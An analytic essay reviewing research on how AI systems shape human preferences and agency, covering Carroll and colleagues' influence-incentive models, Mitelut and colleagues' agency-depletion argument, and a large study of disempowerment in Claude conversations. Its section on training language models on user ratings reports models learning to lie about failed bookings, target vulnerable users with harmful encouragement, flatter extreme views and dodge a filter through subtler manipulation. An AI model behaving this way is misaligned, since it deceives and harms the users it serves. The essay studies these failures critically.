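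Another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. Before the system influences her, a person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Afterwards she gives 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. Real-time reward favours influence because she rates everything higher after being influenced. If the student in the first section rated everything more generously once she relied on her assistant, the same objective would favour making her reliant, even if she never wanted that.

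### Holding people to their first wishes

An alternative is to serve only the preferences a person has at the start. If the system ignores her later preferences, it seems to have no reason to change them. This works for ordinary Bob, whom the system leaves alone.

However, the result depends on when the developers take the measurement. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he somehow returns to his ordinary self and objects, the system will show him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term they use for one person's preferences. They leave aside whether a whole society could lock in its values.

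Lock-in can also happen with beliefs less extreme than conspiracy theories. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie approves of at a time when he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, although Charlie would otherwise have questioned them later. Asking him again every few months what he approves of might not help, because a person whose preferences have been constantly reinforced may sincerely say that he wants to keep them.

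Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead him to reject them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Their subject, whom they name Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition will motivate him to start. Once he is living as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. He rates his life at −10 at each step for as long as this continues, and the assistant's policy would be the same however low that rating was.

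The −10 doesn't prove that the assistant has wronged Derek. Plenty of people pursue difficult vocations, are miserable for years and would be angry with a friend who let them quit. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy. But a friend who had urged him to write would at some point take his regrets seriously, and this assistant gives them no weight. If he concludes that he should stop, the assistant will work against him, which threatens one of the conditions for the ambition to remain his own.

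### Influence and the time horizon

A system's influence on a person has to be defined relative to a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system always does nothing. Let P₀ be the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states under π₀, and P_π the distribution under another policy π. Then π influences the person if P_π ≠ P₀. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

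This definition includes side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change what people wanted, the objective would count as creating an influence incentive. The system would not need a plan to change anyone or a representation of their preferences.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It covers finite, deterministic cases with two cognitive states, θ_N (natural) and θ_I (influenced). The person starts in θ_N with the world in state s₀. She moves to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach, and she never moves back. Write s_I for the state just after that action and Π_N for the set of policies that never influence her. Finally, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when the system follows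 π from s and θ. The theorem states that if some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε, with the maximum over all π′ in Π_N,

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for a sufficiently large horizon H.

If a changed person would give even slightly higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. In the proof, reaching the right state and making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so any loss during those steps matters less to the average as the horizon grows. After the change, the influencing policy gains on every non-influencing one, and its lead over h steps eventually exceeds εh. A finite model has only finitely many non-influencing policies, so some horizon is long enough for the influencing policy to outperform them all.

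The theorem does not quite cover Bob, because he returns to his ordinary self whenever the system does nothing, but his case depends on the same comparison of loss and gain. More importantly, the theorem does not apply to people who are no easier to please after they change. It shows only what follows if relying on an assistant makes people give higher ratings over the years, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

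Long planning horizons cause the problem, but shortening them does not work in general. Bob would be safe from a system that planned only two steps ahead, but a short horizon can also favour clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with all later recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait because it ignores this later effect. A longer horizon takes the effect into account and favours real news, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it also lets a system find strategies that a system with a short horizon could never carry out, such as building up an addictive habit.

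There may be no horizon that avoids both problems. Lengthening the horizon can make influence optimal, and lengthening it further can make influence suboptimal again. In one constructed case, inaction yields a reward of 1 at every step, while influence yields −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

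Developers can also be wrong about how far ahead their system looks. A recommender may appear to look only one step ahead because it chooses each video separately. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, such a recommender will converge on the policy of a system that plans ahead if it chooses videos by predicted watch time for the whole session and its developers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions.

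### Eight ways to count changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to step t. In every row but the last, the system maximizes the expected value of the formula shown. The last row sets conditions on the policy instead.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
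|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections, and favours converting Bob even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | Later preferences that do not count should give no reason to change them | Locks her in, and can still push her away from where she started |
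| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) r(θ, t) | She should be free to change as she would have without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), for policies with P_π = P₀ | A ban on influence removes the problem | Rules out good influence and may leave the system with little to do |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) at the present step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Chooses clickbait, and performs worse at tasks that need planning |
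| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Some preferences are the right ones, such as those she would have if fully informed | Someone must choose θ*, and serving it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, expected reward under π is at least that under π₀; no other such policy is better for one θ and as good for the rest | No version of her should be worse off than without the system | Often only inaction meets the test |

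Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare training recommenders on engagement to optimising real-time reward, and some ways of training language models on human ratings to optimising final reward. They warn that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. Without those assumptions, training mixes the judgements of many people in many moods. The result resembles a privileged reward, except that nobody deliberately chose the state θ*, and perhaps no real person could be in it.

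Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD behave acceptably in the Bob, Derek and clickbait cases, but in all three they do so by taking the default action. ParetoUD, which the paper proposes, combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". It does allow some influence, as in the paper's example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant persuade Taylor to take up either career.

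An assistant that picked nursing for the student in the first section when she was stuck would pass this test, because she would be glad of the choice in every cognitive state she could reach. If she wanted to work the question out herself, the model could represent that only indirectly, through a low rating for the assistant's act of persuasion, because its reward functions do not evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that including such evaluations might capture personal autonomy better.

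### The same numbers for a welcome influence

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will make her energetic, or leave her alone, and she will stay tired. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. When energetic, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on evenings when she is tired.

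These numbers and the transitions match Bob's, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think the trainer should nudge Diana. If they are right, any objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and rewards will give the wrong answer in at least one case, because it has to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify which influence is legitimate.

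Someone could avoid the conclusion by denying that the cases differ. Perhaps Diana's refusal deserves as much respect as Bob's, and a trainer that overrides it for the sake of her better self is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues take this possibility seriously. But anyone who thinks all such influence is wrong must also object to much teaching and therapy, which people often resist at first and are later glad of.

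A better reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Diana might have hired the trainer to push her on bad evenings. She can see how a nudge works, and would probably not disavow her energy if she learned that a nudge had produced it, whereas Bob might well disavow his new beliefs if he saw how the system had selected his videos. A designer could add such facts to the model, and the two cases would no longer look the same. However, someone would have to decide which facts matter and find a way to collect them from millions of users. The result rules out determining legitimacy from a table of ratings, but it does not rule out judging legitimacy on other grounds.

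### Doing nothing in a world full of AI

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on the inaction policy. Carroll and colleagues assume that this policy exists but admit that it is hard to specify in practice. Their clickbait example shows the difficulty, since a recommender has to recommend something. They treat showing ordinary news as the inactive choice because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, and they call this somewhat arbitrary.

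Inaction is even harder to define for the student. It could mean that the assistant stays silent the next time she asks what to do. After ten years of reliance, silence might leave her helpless, and almost any answer would look good by comparison. Or it could mean that she never had an assistant, but her friends and teachers did and passed on what they learned from theirs. It could also mean that nobody uses AI, but no developer can observe what she would have wanted in that world.

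The definition gives odd results when several systems act at once. Suppose she puts the same question to two assistants, both recommend law, and either recommendation would have been enough to change her mind. If either assistant had done nothing, her preferences would have developed the same way, so by the definition neither influenced her, although together they did. Every company in a market could truthfully report that its product had no influence, even if the products as a group changed what a generation wanted.

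A ban on influence would also preserve the effects of whatever is already influencing her. If a video feed is making her ashamed of her body, an assistant under the constraint P_π = P₀ would have to treat that shame as part of her "natural" development and could not talk her out of it.

*Constructive Alignment* concludes that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that designers should govern it instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. This seems right for any assistant that people use every day, but it means giving up the only standard in the model that did not require a judgement about good and bad influence. A developer could still compare two versions of an assistant by giving each to a randomly chosen group and measuring how differently their preferences develop, without claiming that either group shows what people would naturally want.

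### Training on the user's approval

The DR-MDP examples prove that certain failures can happen, but not that training a real language model would produce them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a related early test of what a model learns from users' ratings when some users reward bad behaviour. Developers commonly train language models on ratings from paid annotators, but they also have an interest in training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which cost nothing to collect.

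The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The same model also simulated the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in the advice conversations described below. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and simulated ratings, trained the model towards the conversations with high ratings and away from those with low ones, and repeated the process with the new version. They used four kinds of conversation:

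- In therapy conversations, users expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of the simulated users went ahead.
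- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when only 2 percent of the therapy users gave harmful answers good ratings. The model learned to recognize those users from their character descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

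The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

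Much of this is deception or plain bad advice, which is a different problem from the student's. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the model steered users towards an action that raised their later ratings. But that result depended on simulated users who enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the users already had the harmful wish, so the model served it without having to create it.

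The experiment had no human participants, and its conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with the shorter horizons. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. The experiment therefore did not test the slow change in what a person wants that the theorem concerns.

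Sharma and colleagues found that real users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably. This suggests that a developer who trained a model directly on users' ratings could end up rewarding more of these conversations, though it does not show that training caused the ones in the study.

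## The argument that intent alignment depletes agency

Carroll and colleagues showed that some objectives favour changing a person, given the right ratings and a long enough horizon. Mitelut and colleagues make the much stronger claim that any AI system aligned only with human intentions will reduce people's power over their own future "by design rather than accident". They entered the argument in the AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition held by the funder Open Philanthropy, as a reason to expect that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

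They consider systems that are far more capable than people, understand human values perfectly and do not seek power for its own sake. In their online summary, they also predict that such systems will deceive people, but the argument does not depend on deception. It relies on three claims: that AI changes the world that produces people's intentions, that feeling in control is poor evidence of control, and that the easiest way to satisfy people's goals can be to simplify those goals.

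### Intentions have causes

Many definitions of alignment use human judgement as the standard. Mitelut and colleagues quote the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who counts a system as aligned if it takes no action that people would judge bad. In their diagram of this kind of definition, nothing influences the human evaluation. They propose a loop instead, in which social and biological causes, including the AI's actions, affect the evaluation. For example, if the student in the first section gets degrees ranked by salary every time she asks about her future, she may start to ask mainly about salary.

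The loop is hard to dispute as a description of people, but it is less fair as a criticism of alignment research. A definition can use someone's judgement as its standard without assuming that nothing affects that judgement, just as a jury's verdict settles a case even though lawyers have tried to influence the jurors. The loop does expose a weakness in testing, however. A developer who checks only whether the system's behaviour matches the user's intentions will find a good match even if the user has adapted to the system rather than the other way around.

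### Feeling in control

Someone who is losing control of her life may not notice. Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, from actual control. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that evolution gave people this feeling as a proxy for real control. The proxy worked for most of human history because what people intended was closely linked to what was good for them. A highly capable AI could break that link by shaping an intention and then helping to fulfil it. The student wanted her job, applied for it and got it, so she has every reason to feel in control of her life.

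If people's sense of control is unreliable, a survey in which most users say they feel in control is weak evidence that they are. But a user who feels that AI has taken over her life could also be mistaken, and the gap between feeling in control and being in control does not show that anyone has lost any control.

Mitelut and colleagues also argue that predictability itself reduces agency, since anyone who can tell what you will do next has some power over you. They cite research on predicting people's choices from their brain activity, including some evidence that a choice can be predicted before the person is aware of having made it. They expect the technology to improve quickly. By their count, the number of single neurons that scientists could record at once doubled every 7.4 years from the 1950s to the 2010s, then reached a million in mice within about a decade.

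Predicting a person's choices threatens their agency only if someone wants to get around their judgement and has the opportunity, like a salesman who has worked out which appeal a customer can't resist. A woman who knows that her husband will refuse a bribe doesn't weaken his agency by knowing it. Recording a million neurons in a mouse is also far from reading a person's career plans. The neuroscience may show that people have less insight into their choices than they think, but the argument is incomplete without a reason for the AI to exploit that.

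### Goals that are easier to satisfy

Mitelut and colleagues argue that intent alignment depletes agency because an AI can satisfy simple goals more easily than complicated ones. Suppose a woman wants a demanding career, close friendships, solitude and adventure. No plan gives her all of these in full. The best available compromises form a Pareto frontier, where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. They argue that this frontier moves as the AI acts. The AI does best on the goals that are easy to satisfy, those goals become more important to her, and the next compromise favours them further. In their account, she ends up with only a few goals, which the AI can easily satisfy.

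The paper illustrates the process with a mouse on a grid whose squares contain rich food, basic food, social contact, a danger and something unknown. An AI that optimizes the mouse's rewards removes the danger, then other squares, until the mouse has only the minimum it needs to survive.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2024) developed the argument in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper. They base it on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Fulfilled intentions are usually a fair sign that someone's life is going well. But they argue that once a powerful system makes fulfilling intentions its target, taking control away from people becomes the best solution to the increasingly complex problems it has to solve.

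Whether that follows depends on which intentions count. Mitelut and colleagues describe an intent-aligned system as one that chooses the action with the highest expected value given a human intention, I. If I is the student's intention when she asked for help becoming a surgeon, the system does not improve its score by later making her content with an easier job. Changing her mind raises the score only if I changes when she does and she becomes easier to please, as Bob did, and an objective may not meet those conditions.

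The gap is wider under Christiano's definition of intent alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do. A system trying to do what the student wants would not try to narrow what she wants. It could still do so as a side effect, if years of good advice left her less and less interested in anything the advice had not covered. The worry is reasonable, but whether this happens depends on facts about people, so the claim that intent-aligned systems are "guaranteed" to reduce agency is too strong.

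The argument also applies to many things besides AI. A reader of Mitelut and colleagues' summary thought that modern cities, capitalism, religion, mass media and electoral democracy also deplete agency substantially. All of them influence what people want while giving them some of what they want. A city makes it impractical to live off one's own harvest, but it also offers many trades that villages lack. Since an influence on people's goals may narrow or widen them, the argument has to explain why AI would reliably narrow them.

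### Agency as a sum of future goals

If neither satisfaction nor the feeling of control is a reliable guide, researchers need another way to measure agency. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the future availability of achievable goals that promote her well-being. She must have the means to reach these goals and be free from domination. In Pettit's work, a person is dominated if someone has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if they never use it.

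This notion of agency is narrower than the capacity to form goals, deliberate about them and act on them. It depends on which good goals will be open to the student, and working out which to pursue doesn't count in itself. If her assistant kept medicine, law and music open to her throughout her twenties, she could have a high degree of agency in this sense without ever making a decision by herself. Her reliance on the assistant would count as a loss only if it eventually closed off some of those goals or put her in someone's power.

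In slightly simplified notation, let f(gᵢ, t) be the contribution that goal gᵢ makes to a person's agency at time t. The function F adds up these contributions:

F(t) = Σᵢ f(gᵢ, t)

The function K gives the new total after an action a:

K(a) = Σᵢ f(gᵢ, t + 1 | a)

K can rise even if the action ruins one goal, provided it improves another by more. To prevent this, K′ gives each goal a weight Uᵢ:

K′(a) = Σᵢ Uᵢ f(gᵢ, t + 1 | a)

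Here Uᵢ is 1 if the goal has kept or increased its value, and a lower number, ε, if the goal has lost value.

Suppose medicine and music each contribute 5 to the student's agency. Her assistant suggests a summer course that would raise medicine to 9 and lower music to 2. With a loss weight of 0.25, chosen purely for illustration, the calculation is:

| Goal | Before | After | Weight | Weighted value after |
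|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Music | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | | 9.5 |

The plain sum rises from 10 to 11, so the course is better by K. The weighted sum falls to 9.5, so a system that used K′ to protect her agency would reject it. With any weight above 0.5, the weighted sum would exceed 10 and the course would pass. Mitelut and colleagues allow ε to take any value, including one that permits no loss, so the verdict depends on the value someone chooses.

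The weight also has no effect when a goal disappears entirely, because it multiplies only what remains of the goal. If music fell to 0 and medicine rose to 10.5, the weighted sum would be 10.5 whatever the weight. A designer who wanted to stop goals from disappearing would do better to penalize each loss according to its size.

The full objective extends the calculation to everyone an action affects and combines it with reward. Agency and reward can easily compete, although Mitelut and colleagues describe them as separate objectives that do not. If a system added the two together, one extra unit of reward would put the summer course ahead, since 9.5 + 1 is more than 10. The system could avoid this by testing agency first and comparing rewards only among the actions that pass. The summary's author leaned toward this approach when a reader objected that agency is itself a human value, which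 an aligned system should learn along with the rest. He replied that agency needs priority and probably belongs outside standard optimization.

Mitelut and colleagues admit that computing a person's agency is challenging, and that nobody yet knows how biology, upbringing and culture combine to produce it. They count only goals that aim at well-being, so losing the chance to become a heroin addict does not reduce a person's agency under their measure. This restriction is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which goals are good for a person, and the measure becomes paternalistic if the person being measured disagrees.

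Even correct numbers would leave out how a change came about. A young woman who thinks for a year and gives up serious music for medicine may also go from 5 and 5 to 9 and 2. K′ gives her decision the same score as a change that an assistant nudged her into. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem with Bob and Diana, whose numbers matched although most people would judge their cases differently. Any serious commitment closes off other goals, so a rule that penalizes every such loss would discourage people from using their agency.

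### Four options and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues also ran computer simulations of agency loss. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options, which pay out with different probabilities but have the same expected value. She learns by temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a learner adjusts its estimate of an option according to the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In this simple setting, the rule is

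new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α sets how quickly she learns.

All four options are equally good in the long run, so any way of choosing is optimal. Her estimates of the options' values rise and fall with her luck, and the values themselves also drift at random to represent gradual changes in life.

Then the researchers add an AI that knows the values perfectly and has no aims of its own. At each step, it recommends the best option, and the recommendation slightly raises that option's value. Although this increase is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, her choices concentrate on a single option over 10,000 steps.

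A rough calculation helps explain why such a small nudge matters. Suppose the drift is a simple random walk with steps of typical size d. Its ups and downs mostly cancel, so after 10,000 steps it has typically moved an option's value by about √10,000 × d, or 100d. A nudge of d/200 that always favours the same option adds up to 10,000 × d/200, or 50d. The nudge is almost impossible to see against the drift at any one step, but its total effect is half as large as the drift's typical effect. The nudge also tends to keep favouring the same option, because each recommendation makes that option more likely to be the best next time.

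The most useful idea in the simulations is that an influence can be too small to detect in any one exchange and still determine where someone ends up.

The researchers also tried a version in which the AI never updates its initial knowledge of the person's values, an approach others had proposed for recommenders that polarize their users. The results were similar, and the person's choices still narrowed.

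The researchers assumed in their simulations that recommending an option makes it more valuable, so how much the result supports the argument depends on how often that is true. The assumption sometimes holds, as when a café that a popular app recommends earns enough to hire a better cook. But the café may also become so crowded that its regulars stop enjoying it. If recommendations lowered an option's value, the same AI would recommend one option until it lost its lead and then move on to another, which would spread choices out. The simulations provide no evidence about whether recommendations more often raise or lower an option's value.

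The model also does not clearly distinguish changing a person from changing the world. The nudge raises the value of an action in the world, and the simulated person learns to prefer that action because the reward is higher. The café's customers respond to better food in the same way, and nobody would say that the cook had altered their values. To model the student, the simulation would have to separate how good an option is from how much she has come to care about it.

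Another difficulty is that the researchers treat a spread of choices as a sign of agency. Without the AI, only luck distinguishes the four options in the long run, so a spread of choices among them means little. Someone who varies their pick among four equally good breakfast cereals exercises little agency by doing so. A person can also have agency without varied choices, as a nurse who has loved her work for thirty years does.

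The spread also differs from the function F. The other three options can remain available even when choices are concentrated, and if the nudge only raises the favoured option's value, F could increase while the spread collapses. K′ would not penalize the AI either, because the AI would not have caused any goal to lose value. Mitelut and colleagues could reply that options people never choose tend to disappear, for example because shops close or skills fade. This often happens, but a model would need to include that process to capture the loss.

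Finally, the simulated person ends up with much more total reward than she would have had without the AI. If reward represents how well her life is going, the assistant found something good and made it better. To call this a harm, the researchers have to value her other options for some reason besides the reward they bring. They might point out that her favourite option could fail one day and leave her with nothing else she cares about. But it never fails in these runs, so the simulated person never suffers for her narrow choices.

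The simulations show that choices can narrow around one option even if an AI represents a person's values perfectly and has no intention of manipulating her. This gives some support to the second premise of the general argument, that a system can meet its target without keeping the process behind that target intact. It gives almost no support to the third premise, that useful AI systems tend to damage the process, because the researchers built that tendency into the simulations.

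### Who evaluates the effects

If AI can shape people's intentions without their noticing, people may be unable to judge how it affects their agency. Mitelut and colleagues accept this, and want to remove as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations and have highly capable AI systems assess their own effects on people. They add that preserving agency does not require a system's outputs to be interpretable or truthful.

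This lets the assistant override the human judgement that the proposal is meant to protect. Suppose the student, now a lawyer, decides to sell her flat and sail around the world. Her assistant calculates that the trip would close off several careers and refuses to help. She says she has thought about this for years, but the assistant has reason to discount that, because her intentions may come from earlier influence. If she cannot overrule it, it dominates her in Pettit's sense, and she has lost agency under the definition the assistant is applying. Allowing the assistant to be untruthful makes this worse, because she might never learn why her plans kept failing.

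One way to limit the problem would be to let the AI warn but not block. She could then read its reasons and go sailing anyway. But leaving the decision with her would again rely on the human judgement that Mitelut and colleagues distrust, so they would have to accept some risk that she has been influenced.

The research agenda called agency foundations includes a more promising compromise, which is to formalize rights that countries already recognize, such as freedom from enslavement and the right to political power in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People would then decide publicly what deserves protection, and an AI would only assess whether an action threatened it. Applying a right to a particular case still takes judgement, but courts have long done this and usually allow appeals.

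The rest of the agenda covers games in which a nearly all-powerful but benevolent AI has to deal safely with people, how AI systems represent the agency of others, and models that learn to predict behaviour from brain and body data. Building these models would develop the same predictive power that the paper describes as a threat, but it argues that researchers need to know how accurate such models can become to prevent harmful uses.

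Mitelut and colleagues are more cautious about the remedy in the 2024 version. In the earlier preprint, they held that developers need to treat agency separately when optimizing a system, whereas *Position* says that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for". The 2024 abstract also leaves out the simulations and the proposal that AI systems make the evaluations. The diagnosis is almost as strong as before, since the introduction still maintains that intent-aligned systems converge on strategies that reduce human agency.

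Other researchers have since taken up the concern. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the term "agency loss" for cases where systems follow people's intentions correctly but still make those people more predictable and dependent. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which evaluates how well AI assistants support human agency, cites the preprint.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting several measures of agency side by side rather than a single total like F. These include whether users keep meaningful control over their goals and whether an assistant supports their relationships or replaces them. It also suggests testing whether users can explain why the assistant recommended something and what the alternatives were, a test the student could fail even with every career open to her.

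## How AI advice enters people's value judgements

Mitelut and colleagues simulated advice as a small number added to an option's value. In real conversations, advice affects people's values in more ordinary ways. Joan, an invented pharmacist whose father has begun to forget things, asks an AI assistant about him over the course of a year. Five of their exchanges each show one way this can happen.

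### Joan and her father

Joan tells an AI assistant that she ought to do more for her dad but is so tired of it all, and asks for help with a message to her brother Martin. The assistant writes, "I'd like us to share Dad's care more fairly." Joan thinks that is exactly what she meant and sends it. But what she typed expressed guilt and exhaustion, and perhaps a wish to see her father on a day when she didn't have to bathe him. The assistant turned a half-formed wish into a request for fairness. Martin replies that he pays for the cleaner, they argue about who does more, and after a week of defending a fair division, Joan really does want one. It may be impossible to tell whether she already wanted this when she asked for help or came to want it because of the assistant's wording.

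Next, she asks what her choices are. The assistant lists a day centre, a paid carer and a care home, from cheapest to most expensive. All three are sensible, but the list leaves out going part-time and looking after him herself, an idea she had in the spring and hasn't returned to. Because the list is ordered by price, she compares prices first. Every list has to leave something out and put something first, so the assistant could not have answered her without influencing her in some way like this.

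When Martin doesn't reply for two days, Joan tells the assistant that he is leaving everything to her. The assistant agrees that he is avoiding his responsibilities, but he is actually working nights. This factual mistake affects a value judgement, because Joan now thinks she owes Martin less. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery before accuracy.

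Joan then asks whether it is selfish to want her father in a care home. "No," the assistant answers, "your own health has to come first." That may be good advice, but Joan had never said that her health came first. If she accepts this, she ranks health above duty without having compared the two.

By the following summer, her father is in a home and Joan has two weeks' leave. The assistant has a record of her choices from a hard year when she always picked rest, so it suggests that she stay alone in a cottage by the sea. She likes the idea and books it. She has begun to miss her father but has hardly mentioned this, and the assistant's prediction is based on what she wanted before.

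Tomašev and colleagues give a simple model of this last pathway. Let V be a person's values and M the assistant's record of them, both as positions on a scale. At each step, the assistant learns, so M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. Its advice also draws the person back, so V moves a fraction α of the way towards M:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

change in V due to the assistant = α(M(t) − V(t))

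Suppose experience pushes Joan's values along the scale by a steady amount f per step. The record lags behind her, and the gap between them settles at f/(α + λ). Her values then move by λf/(α + λ) per step instead of f. With the illustrative values λ = 0.1 and α = 0.25, she changes at about 29 percent of the speed she otherwise would. With the same α, an assistant that updated its record fully at every step (λ = 1) would slow her only to 80 percent, while one that never updated it (λ = 0) would eventually stop her from changing at all. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull α and do not measure it, so the calculation shows only how much her rate of change depends on how quickly the assistant updates its record.

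They also assume that people use an assistant more when its record matches their values. Joan and her assistant could therefore continue to agree closely while both lost touch with her circumstances.

None of the five pathways requires an influence incentive, which Carroll and colleagues defined as an objective whose best policies all change the person's preferences. Sycophancy usually needs some reward for pleasing people, which developers provide when they train on users' approval. But that training would reward agreement with Joan even if her preferences never changed. The other four pathways arise simply from an AI being useful, such as by writing the message or giving the verdict someone asks for.

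An influence incentive would affect the direction of the advice. If an assistant benefited from Joan being easy to satisfy, it might always put the least demanding option first. Removing the incentive would remove that slant, but Joan would still be choosing from a list the assistant wrote.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for potentially disempowering influence in a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They distinguished three kinds of distortion, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Her belief is distorted if she comes to think the forest is only scrubland. Her value judgement is distorted if she knows what the forest is but, under pressure she doesn't notice, ranks economic needs above nature, contrary to her own values. Her action is distorted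 if she understands the facts and her own values but, short of time, asks the assistant to write her public comment and submits something that doesn't express her position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. They compare this to the position of a patient whose doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she understands about her illness, which creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

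Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding, leaving 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also had Claude summarize groups of similar conversations so that they could study patterns without reading people's messages.

Under the rating instructions, if Claude tells a user to take a job because he has said he values stability, this counts only towards distorted action, since Claude is applying the user's own values. Telling him to take it because it pays more, when he has never said that pay is his priority, also counts towards distorted value judgement. Agreeing with a value judgement the user has already expressed doesn't count towards that category. Offering several perspectives, or helping the user clarify his values, counts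 as healthy.

Under these rules, the verdict on Joan's selfishness and the confident claim about Martin's motives would count, and the message to him might. The list of care options probably would not, although it may have influenced her just as much. Rating single conversations also could not detect the effect of a year of stored choices. The study therefore provides little evidence about two of the five pathways.

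To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four related factors. Opus gave the same rating in 74 percent of cases and came within one level in 96 percent. One level is a generous margin on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The sample was also small and chosen to include many serious conversations, so it can't show how often Opus rates an ordinary one severe. Only about one conversation in 2,000 gets that rating, so even rare mistakes could inflate the figure. The first filter causes errors in the other direction, since in a separate check it removed about 12 percent of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe for some distortion.

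Anthropic, in its own post about the study, gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A mild rating can apply when a user keeps asking Claude to make minor value judgements for him, even if Claude responds well each time. One example of a moderate rating in the instructions is a user who wants to study art while his parents want him to study engineering. Claude tells him, once and very confidently, that his parents are right.

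About one in 190 conversations (7,883) had moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements. That average includes software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Fewer than 1 percent of software development conversations had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

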